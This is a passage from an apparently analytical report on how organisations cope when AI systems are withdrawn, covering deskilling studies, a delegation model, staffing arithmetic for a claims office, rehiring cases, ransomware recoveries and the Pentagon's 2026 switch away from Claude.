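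Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the studies of experts, because the two groups of developers should have been alike at the start. But the study covered only one session, and a developer who did poorly on the quiz might have caught up within a week of using the library. Among developers with the AI assistant, those who had it write the code tended to score below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things scored about as well as the developers without AI. They chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious developers may simply have learned more.

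*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes a school experiment with a similar result. Students who could use the AI model GPT-4 freely while practising scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints but not answers did not lower exam scores.

In colonoscopy, newcomers seem to fare better. The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after losing it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained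 without it, but the study compared only six doctors and used existing records.

These results are consistent if learning depends on how much of the task the AI leaves to the learner. A trainee whose AI marks a spot on the screen still has to examine it, and a student with a hint still has to solve the problem, but an AI agent that settles an entire claim leaves a junior assessor nothing to practise on. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a further concern from Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can deprive juniors of the chance to learn beside them.

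### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An organisation can lose knowledge even when each of its employees is competent. The Finnish firm's accountants, managers and supplier had once known between them that somebody must allocate the differences in write-offs, but after some years only the supplier knew. The one employee with up-to-date training in the software left soon after the managers decided to drop it, and the firm had to hire consultants from the company that made it.

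Testing individuals would not have revealed this gap. An accountant might have answered every question about write-offs correctly without knowing that the step was her job. A manual that described only the work people did would not have helped either, because it would have left out the steps the software performed. Once the clients' questions had exposed the gap, the firm could fill it mainly by finding someone who knew the missing step, and the supplier's consultants did. If every firm in an industry gave the same task to similar AI agents, there might be no one with that knowledge to call.

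### How quickly people relearn

People who once knew something usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that a month after memorising lists of syllables, he could relearn them in about a fifth less time than he first needed. Bahrick (1984) tested people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They forgot a good deal in the first three to six years but kept much of the rest for decades.

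Former experts should therefore recover fastest. If the Polish doctors' problem was attention, they might recover in only days or weeks. The accountants needed much longer, but they had given up the whole task for years, and tax law had changed. People who never learned the work need the full training time, as well as someone to teach them. Becoming an experienced claims assessor, for example, takes years. An organisation's recovery is harder to predict, because it can't start relearning a step until someone notices that the step is missing.

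None of these studies directly measures how much faster an expert relearns professional work after years of automation. The Finnish firm employed both an accountant who had known the work before and one who hadn't, but the researchers did not measure the two accountants' progress.

People also gain skills while using AI, and some earlier research on business software found that workers learned as much as they lost. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study in which employees knew less about the task but more about the system that performed it. This may be a good trade while the system is running. A claims assessor who becomes expert at directing AI agents is more productive, but most of that new skill becomes useless when the insurer withdraws the agents, though the ability to judge whether a result is right remains useful.

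*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on colonoscopy, is more optimistic. It discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced and the best doctors kept improving. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. All the before-and-after comparisons have this weakness, whether or not they show a loss. A better design would randomly assign some experts to work with AI and others without it, and test them all unaided.

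### A model in which recovery almost stops

*The enrichment paradox* is much more pessimistic. It models mathematically how people's ability changes as they delegate work to AI, and Park and colleagues conclude from this that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. If that were right, withdrawing AI would soon become pointless.

The model follows two quantities. H is human ability at a task, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is the fraction of the work that people delegate, much like the share in the cost formula. They change over time according to two equations:

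dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first part of the upper equation is learning. People learn at a rate α, only from work they still do themselves (1 − D), and more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − H). Learning also depends on H itself, so people with little ability learn slowly. The small number ε stands for what someone with no ability can learn from schools and training. The second part is forgetting, which has a rate β and speeds up as people delegate more. In the lower equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability K exceeds their own and when others are delegating, where D̄ is the average level of delegation. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences.

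As long as K is below 1, people tend either to keep their full ability and delegate nothing, or to delegate everything and lose their ability, depending on where they start. In the paper's simulations, which add random variation between people, average ability falls from 0.59 when K is 0.85 to 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues call this an enrichment paradox because a slightly better AI leaves people much less able.

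The threshold between the two outcomes matters when people are free to go back to delegating, as in Lambiotte's model of voluntary AI use. An order that withdraws the AI sets D to 0 and keeps it there. The forgetting term then drops out of the upper equation, leaving dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), which is positive for every level of ability below 1. So after an enforced withdrawal the model has no threshold, and people recover from any starting level of ability, though recovery may be slow.

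They also recover much faster than the paper suggests. With its standard values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, someone with zero ability starts learning at a rate of 0.0005 per unit of time. The paper says reaching half of full ability takes about 2,000 units, which is 1 divided by that starting rate. But learning speeds up as ability grows, and solving the equation gives about 92 units. A separate test in the paper gives 77.8 units, which matches the solution for a person who starts at 0.01 instead of 0.

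Recovery can be as fast as decline. With the paper's standard forgetting rate of 0.03, a person who delegates everything takes about 69 units of time to fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and about as long to climb back after withdrawal.

The remaining slowness comes from the assumption that learning depends on existing ability. The table shows how long people take to reach half of full ability after withdrawal under different assumptions. The last column replaces the learning term with α(1 − H), which removes that dependence and makes beginners learn fastest.

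| Ability when the AI is withdrawn | Published equation, ε = 0.01 | More outside training, ε = 0.25 | Learning that doesn't depend on existing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 22 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 10 | 7 |

The evidence in the paper doesn't show which column is right. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from the studies of endoscopists, students, pilots and users of satellite navigation with a formula that leaves out learning. Some of these estimates are also doubtful. The students scored lower than classmates who had practised without AI, which suggests they learned less rather than forgot more. For pilots, the paper treats a 38 percent failure rate on certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of ability over 20 years. It also fits the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, but scores could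 have fallen for many other reasons. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

The Finnish accountants provide a rough test. Suppose they forgot at 2 percent a week, the rate the paper derives from the Polish endoscopists, and the ratio of learning to forgetting was the same as in its standard case. After seven years of complete delegation, their ability would have been practically zero. According to the equation, they would have reached about a quarter of full ability two years after the withdrawal and half after about two years and seven months. If learning had stayed at its starting rate, as the 2,000-unit figure implies, they would have reached less than 5 percent in two years. The firm reported clear improvement after about two years, which fits the equation and contradicts the claim that recovery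 is practically impossible.

The test is crude because nobody measured the accountants' ability, which surely started above zero, since they were still doing other accounting every day. They also had courses, colleagues and consultants, which means a higher ε in the model. Ebbinghaus found that people relearn material faster than they first learned it, but the model leaves out this further advantage. H describes only what people can do now, so a former expert and a beginner with the same H learn at the same speed.

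### What nobody has measured

In the experiments and clinical studies, people used AI for a single session or some months, or used it for one part of a task. The accounting firm handed over a whole task for years, but nobody tested its staff's skills. There seems to be no study of how well people work unaided after years of delegating whole tasks to AI agents, mainly because few people have done so for that long.

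Good measurements of individual skill would not be enough to fill in the cost formula. The endoscopy studies measured how often doctors found something, but coverage depends mostly on how many cases people can handle in a day. If assessors still judge claims correctly but take three times as long, they can cover only a third of the work. The dosimetrists said they had lost speed, but the researchers did not measure it systematically.

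It is also unclear which skills people keep when they handle only the cases an agent can't. The insurer's remaining assessors have spent two years on unusual claims, so they may have kept their judgement but forgotten the routine steps. Staff at the Finnish firm had forgotten a routine step.

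## Whether the staff and procedures still exist

A firm can lose its human fallback even if its former operators keep their skills. At an insurer, for example, the claims assessors may have left. Even if they stayed, the firm may have closed their logins to the payment system, stopped updating the checklist they worked from, or taken on twice as many claims as their team used to handle.

### A claims office without its agents

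Suppose a claims office once had 100 assessors who each settled 10 claims a day. With AI agents, it now settles 2,000 claims a day and employs 20 assessors. If the office withdraws the agents, those 20 people can settle 200 claims a day at their old speed, or 10 percent of the current volume. If lack of practice has slowed them to 70 percent of that speed, they can settle 140, or 7 percent. The table shows how much each change contributes to the shortfall.

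| Assessors | Claims arriving each day | Speed compared with before | Claims settled each day | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 70% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 100% | 200 | 10% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 70% | 140 | 7% |

Lost speed alone would have left coverage at 70 percent, and the job cuts alone would have reduced it to 20 percent. Refresher training for the remaining staff would therefore achieve little, raising coverage from 7 percent to 10 at most.

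To settle all 2,000 claims at the old speed, the office needs 200 assessors, 180 more than it has. At 15 hires a month, recruiting them takes 12 months, and if each needs three months' training, the last group starts work after 15 months. If all 80 assessors who left came back, the office would still be 100 short, because the number of claims grew after the agents were introduced and those 100 posts never existed.

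New claims would keep arriving during those 15 months. With 21 working days a month, and with trainees settling nothing, the office would settle about 43 percent of them. That would leave a backlog of about 360,000 claims, more than eight months' work for the full staff of 200. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time experienced staff spend teaching. By the fourth month, 45 recruits would be in training at once. If one assessor can teach three of them, 15 of the 20 experienced assessors would be teaching, and the other five would settle only 50 claims a day.

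### Settling urgent claims first

The office can limit the damage by settling urgent claims first. Suppose 200 of each day's 2,000 claims are urgent, such as those from families whose homes have flooded, and settling one of these on time is worth 10 units, compared with 1 unit for a routine claim. The day's claims are then worth 3,800 units, of which the urgent ones account for 2,000. Staff working at the slower speed cover 7 percent of the total value if they take claims in the order they arrive, but 37 percent, or 1,400 units, if they take only urgent claims. At their old speed, they would settle every urgent claim and cover 53 percent.

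Someone has to find the urgent claims first, and the agents may have been doing that too. At one minute per claim, sorting 2,000 claims takes just over four people all day. The remaining staff, still working at the slower speed, settle about 111 urgent claims, and coverage by value drops to 29 percent.

This approach works best when the withdrawal is short. If nobody settled routine claims, about 150,000 would be waiting when the first recruits finished training after four months. A plumber can wait a week for the money to replace stolen tools, but after four months he may have lost his business. Routine claims become urgent as they age, so there would soon be far more urgent claims than 20 people could settle.

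### Job cuts and stopped hiring

Real insurers have begun to cut more jobs. US insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They announced 13,921 in the first 11 months of the year, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025, while employers of all kinds announced 41 percent fewer. The firm's Andy Challenger said insurers were among the companies now citing AI as a reason for cuts, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). But the insurers' cuts announced through November equal about half a percent of the roughly three million people who work in US insurance.

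Employers across all industries attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI between January and November, or 21 percent of the total, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Employers may exaggerate AI's part in these decisions. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn’t buying it* (2026), in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, doubted that labour data supported the explanation. If AI never took over the work, withdrawing it leaves little undone. But where AI does do the work, job cuts weaken the fallback even if they were made for other reasons, such as poor sales, because fewer staff remain who could take the work back.

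A firm can also shrink its staff without dismissing anyone. If one of the claims office's 20 assessors retires each year and the agents absorb the work, the office has no pressing reason to hire a trainee. After five years it has 15 assessors, who could settle 150 claims a day. It also has fewer people to train the recruits it would need if the agents were withdrawn.

Employers appear to be hiring fewer beginners. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, cites the software company Salesforce, which said AI had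 reduced some of its need to hire engineers and customer service staff.

Rohde argues that AI's output hides the loss. Managers see that the work is getting done, conclude that they have replaced the ability to do it, and hire fewer of the beginners who would have become experts. His paper reviews earlier research and offers no new data, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles what happened at the Finnish accounting firm, where managers saw good results and so had no reason to insist on training.

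### Procedures and software that no longer suit people

Staff also need instructions and permission to act. In an office that settles claims by hand, someone updates the checklists when policies change, maintains the standard letters and decides how large a payment each person may approve. Once AI agents settle the claims, nobody uses the checklists, so nobody notices when they go out of date. Two years later, the checklists may describe policies that the insurer no longer sells, and everyone with authority to approve a large payment may have left.

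Companies often document tasks such as data processing and bookkeeping poorly, according to experts interviewed for *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026). TechSpot reported that engineers who left the carmaker Ford took with them knowledge they had often never written down, and that this knowledge never reached the data Ford used to train its AI quality tools.

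Firms usually give AI agents written instructions in ordinary language and can record what the agents do, so the instructions and logs may describe the process better than the old manual did. The instructions and logs will still leave out whatever the model does well without instruction, which a new employee would also need to know.

A firm that rebuilds its software for agents may also remove the screens people used to look up policies and enter decisions, since agents can exchange data with other programs directly. It may stop paying for most of the user licences too. New staff then can't settle claims until someone restores the screens. The Finnish accountants had a similar problem when their new system lacked functions for fixed assets. Few companies publish enough about their internal software to show how common this problem is.

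*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in collections of code created since 2022. In older collections the rise was about 12 percent, which could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if AI generally does the most work in a firm's newest systems, those are also the systems that staff have had the least time to learn to manage without it.

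### More work than people could handle

AI can also raise the volume of work beyond what people can check, as happened at the same company. Its developers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reviews. The average developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent.

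For every 100 changes in the earlier period, people reviewed about 89, and 11 got no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 earlier ones, of which people reviewed about 211, and 99 got no human review. Reviewers were handling more than twice as many changes as before, but nine times as many went without human review. The reviews also became less thorough, with the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment falling from about 39 to 21 percent.

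Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers had to reverse a slightly smaller share of changes than before. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses some defects and gives little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain.

If the company withdrew its AI tools, its developers would still be there. Their output would fall to about 48 percent of its current level if AI caused the whole increase, or to 68 percent on He and colleagues' more cautious estimate. Both figures are far above the claims office's 10 percent. Much of the extra output is new features, which customers can wait for, whereas an insurer owes its policyholders a decision on every claim. But the developers would have to maintain all of the company's code without AI, and that code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026.

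### Companies that brought people back

Several companies have decided that they replaced people with AI too soon. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, fewer than 2 percent of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff, after introducing an AI "voice bot" to sort incoming calls. The following month it reversed the decision and apologised. Information Age reported the Finance Sector Union's claim that call numbers had been rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reported that the 45 workers could stay in their current roles, move within the bank or leave voluntarily, so the bank didn't have to find anyone new.

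Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. About 15 months later it began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human. According to CX Dive, the pilot programme sought students, professionals and entrepreneurs to work remotely, so Klarna was looking mainly for new people, although Information Age wrote that it had rehired some former staff. Klarna said it had directly hired a "small number", according to *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026). The AI continued to handle two-thirds of enquiries. Klarna's chief executive compared the AI's output to that of about 800 people and said the company was giving it more to do, according to OODA Loop.

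Ford's is the largest such case to become public in 2026. The carmaker said in June that it had brought in about 350 experienced engineers over three years, after its AI quality tools proved less effective than it had hoped. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that they included former employees and people from suppliers. Bussewitz reported that Ford had "hired or promoted" the 350, so some had never left. That is about 10 a month, slower than the 15 a month at the invented claims office, although Ford had no withdrawn system to replace and may not have been in a hurry. The engineers review designs, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses AI to inspect parts in 33 plants.

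Surveys suggest that many more companies have done something similar. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32 percent of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles, Hong reported. SHL, which sells tests for assessing workers, surveyed employed adults in the United States and Britain, and 19.1 percent of the Americans said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them back. That share of all employed Americans would be about 30 million people, but employers have attributed only 214,218 announced job cuts to AI since 2023, according to 中财网. Announcements miss many job losses, but a gap this wide suggests that SHL's sample was unusual or that many people understood the question loosely.

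SHL found that about half of those whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) adds that 8 percent would not return on any terms. Employers may be planning to pay less, however. Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less to come back* (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects them to reverse half of their AI layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower wages. Cheaper recruits would often be new to the work and need training, which is why the claims office's recovery is so slow.

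The bank, Klarna and Ford all acted by choice, while the AI was still running and experienced workers were still available. Insurers that had to withdraw their AI agents on the same day would have none of these advantages. They would compete for the same assessors, as airlines competed for spare aircraft during the 737 MAX grounding. Former staff also become harder to recruit over time. Of the claims office's 80 former assessors, only 26 would remain after five years if a fifth of those still available retired or settled into other careers each year.

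### Going back to pen and paper

Cyberattacks have forced companies to return to manual work without warning. On 19 March 2019, criminals encrypted data on computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay a ransom. The BBC later reported that the attack had hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites and that staff had turned to pen and paper.

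Hydro's smelters kept running almost normally, with more manual work. The attack did more damage to the business that presses heated aluminium into shapes for other manufacturers. Its plants lost their connection to the production systems, and several stopped for a time. A week after the attack, most of this business was running at 70 to 80 percent of normal, but the unit that makes façades, doors and windows was almost at a standstill.

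The plants that kept running had machines that people could still operate directly and workers who knew how to do it. The BBC reported that in some cases retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. Paper worked less well in the offices, where Hydro had trouble with billing, invoicing and reporting, and it published its first-quarter results about five weeks late. Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, mostly from lost sales of pressed aluminium. Its estimate for the first half of the year was 550 to 650 million kroner, or about $60 million to $71 million.

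The Japanese brewer Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems to ransomware on 29 September 2025. The attack left its breweries undamaged, but production stopped because the company couldn't process orders. Staff took orders by phone and wrote them down, and within days the breweries restarted, giving priority to the best-selling beer. October sales were more than 90 percent of the previous year's at the beer business, but only about 60 percent at the soft drinks business. Handwritten orders probably work better for a few products sold in bulk than for a wide range. Electronic ordering did not resume until December.

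Jaguar Land Rover had no such stopgap for its assembly lines. After a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, it stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. A car plant needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and clerks with paper lists probably couldn't keep up.

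An insurer that withdrew its AI agents would be better off than Hydro and Asahi in one way, because it would keep its email and records. But those two companies still employed the people who had used the lost systems, and those people could switch to paper the same day. The insurer would first have to recruit most of its claims staff.

### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Removing a system can also leave extra work for the people who take over. Besides leftover workflows and weakened judgement, Frimpong's "AI debris" includes records that still contain the system's classifications, harm nobody has put right, responsibility nobody has accepted, and lost public trust. For each kind of debris, Frimpong proposes a question that an auditor could answer from evidence. The question for lost capability, for example, is whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system.

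If the claims office withdrew the agents because they had misjudged claims, someone would have to check their past decisions, which could add a good deal of work. The agents would have made 500,000 decisions in a year of 250 working days. Rechecking just 1 percent would take all 20 assessors 25 days at their old speed, and they could not process new claims during that time.

Frimpong's two main cases support only part of this account. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the cabinet resigned in January 2021, is good evidence of unrepaired harm and lost trust, but not of lost capability. Amazon's recruiters reportedly consulted the experimental hiring tool without relying on it alone, so they probably kept their skills. The study of the Finnish accounting firm, which Frimpong also cites, is much better evidence of lost capability than either case.

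### How many organisations could still go back

Most organisations are probably not in the claims office's position. Official figures suggest that most British businesses don't yet use large language models. In the United States, employers attributed fewer than one job cut per thousand workers to AI in the first 11 months of the year. Some of the larger planned cuts will also take years. Blumenfeld reported that Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, intends to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, which would leave at least 70 percent of those posts in place.

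People also still check much of what AI produces, at least in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17 percent of changes showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without such traces, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed that gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents came into use, and it later fell below 30 percent.

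Software developers have reviewed one another's work for decades, so these rates may not apply to claims offices or call centres. The share of work people review is also a poor guide to whether they could take it over. The claims office's 20 assessors could check all 2,000 of the agents' daily decisions if they spent just under five minutes on each. But coverage after a withdrawal would still be only 10 percent, because settling a claim from scratch takes ten times as long as checking it. At the software company, AI wrote about 90 percent of the changes, and people didn't review almost a third of all changes. The company could still withdraw its AI tools more easily than the claims office could, because it had kept its developers.

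## Replacing one AI model with another

If an insurer had to withdraw the AI model behind its claims agents, it would probably look for another model before looking for assessors. The software around the model sends it text and gets text back, so another model can do the same job, and the insurer can keep its redesigned workflow without rehiring anyone. The claims office's 20 remaining assessors could settle at most 200 claims a day, while a large supplier's model can handle 2,000 as easily as 200.

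This advantage shrinks if many firms have to switch at once. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that the AI company Anthropic, in which it has a stake, received 40 percent of companies' spending on language models in 2025. If all the customers of a supplier that size had to leave, its rivals would need to do about 67 percent more work (40 divided by 60, the same calculation as for human drivers replacing robotaxis). The rivals might be able to rent the withdrawn supplier's unused data centres, but probably not in the first week.

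### The steps of a switch

Before a firm can use a new model, it needs a contract with the new supplier, and its security staff have to approve sending customers' data there. Engineers then connect the model to the firm's data and tools. An AI agent that handles insurance claims, for example, may be connected to systems for looking up policies, sending letters and releasing payments, each with its own permissions.

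They also have to rewrite the prompts, the written instructions that tell the model what to do. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that changing only the layout of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to layout, but a prompt that staff have adjusted for two years is likely to contain many corrections specific to one model.

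The firm then has to test the whole system again, even if it has only moved to another version of the same model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same programming problems to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program expecting only code would have failed. Finally, the people who work with the agents have to learn what the new model gets wrong.

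Suppose these steps take the claims office 14 weeks with a supplier it has never used, one week with a rival model it has already approved and tested, and one day with an earlier version of the withdrawn model. Until the replacement is running, the assessors settle 200 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day.

| Fallback | Time until it takes over | Claims waiting by then |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same model | 1 working day | 1,800 |
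| Rival model, already approved and tested | 5 working days | 9,000 |
| Rival model, new to the firm | 70 working days | 126,000 |
| Newly recruited assessors | 15 months | About 360,000 |

Even the slowest switch between models leaves about a third as much backlog as recruitment does. If the order allows enough time, the office can complete every step while the old agents are still working, and no backlog builds up. The cost is then mostly F, the one-off switching cost in the cost formula.

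### The order to remove Claude

The best-documented switch of this kind took place at the US Department of Defense in 2026. The previous summer, Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its Claude models were the first the military approved for classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The software company Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and target weapons.

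On 27 February, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced measures against Anthropic. Trump banned the company's products across the federal government and gave the military six months to phase out Claude. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the following week. According to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, the Pentagon argued that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes and that no supplier should restrict a critical capability. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, which it considers a violation of fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it says AI is not yet reliable enough.

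In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations and blocked the government-wide ban, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

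### How long the switch took

Two weeks before the order, an official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the military contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said it could take months.

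In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir described installing the new models as simple. But each replacement needed security approval, and staff had to remove Claude from each place where they had connected it. Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said staff were already doing some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel. This is a small example of a human fallback, though nobody measured how much of the work it covered.

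Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that in the first weeks after Claude was replaced, users might keep looking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones. They had learned from experience which of Claude's answers to check. Users with the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn.

Some people also delayed, including one federal agency's chief information officer, who planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This is a sensible bet for one office, but an office that expects an order to be lifted has little reason to prepare for it to take full effect.

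Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI said it had reached a deal to supply the military's classified networks. On 20 March a colonel said that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

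On 10 September, just after the six months had run out, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Most of the switch therefore took about half the shortest time Saunders had forecast, but his forecast was for ordinary certification, and the Pentagon had hurried this migration.

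According to the BBC's sources, whom it cited in early October, Claude was still in Maven in late September. That contradicts Michael's account, unless he and the sources meant different parts of the system. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His statement doesn't resolve the conflict, because the last of the work could have moved in the two weeks before he spoke. Michael and Sankar also both had an interest in describing an easy switch. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

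It is also unclear how well the new models do the work. In the spring, Reuters' sources preferred Claude, and one said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both accounts could be right, since OpenAI had released better models in the meantime, and a six-month phase-out gives rivals time to catch up.

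The tools around the model may matter more than the model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, on 31 August. An official with access to the portal told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. An insurer would have the same problem if it replaced the model behind its AI agents with an equally good one but could not connect the new model to the claims database.

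### Why the Pentagon case was fairly easy

The Pentagon's order came from a dispute over contract terms, not a malfunction that the replacement models might share. Several rivals were willing to take over, and Claude could keep running for six months while they prepared. The Pentagon never planned to give the work back to people. None of these conditions would hold if an authority had to withdraw every model of this kind immediately.

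Claude also did less than the insurer's agents do. In March, Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own, and it could not launch weapons.

Parts of the government also continued to use Anthropic's models. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. An organisation that orders a withdrawal limits the disruption by exempting the uses it would find hardest to replace, much as the FDA did with imported drugs.

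The case shows that an authority may order a withdrawal it expects to be disruptive, even in wartime. The Pentagon was both the authority and the main user, so it bore much of the disruption itself. Losing one supplier is less disruptive for a company that uses several. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin told the Associated Press, O'Brien and Toropin's news agency, that it expected minimal effects because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Michael himself called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

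### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

In an earlier case, users in Italy had no notice. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

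*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, both rose sharply. Output may have recovered because programmers regained access to ChatGPT rather than because they managed without it.

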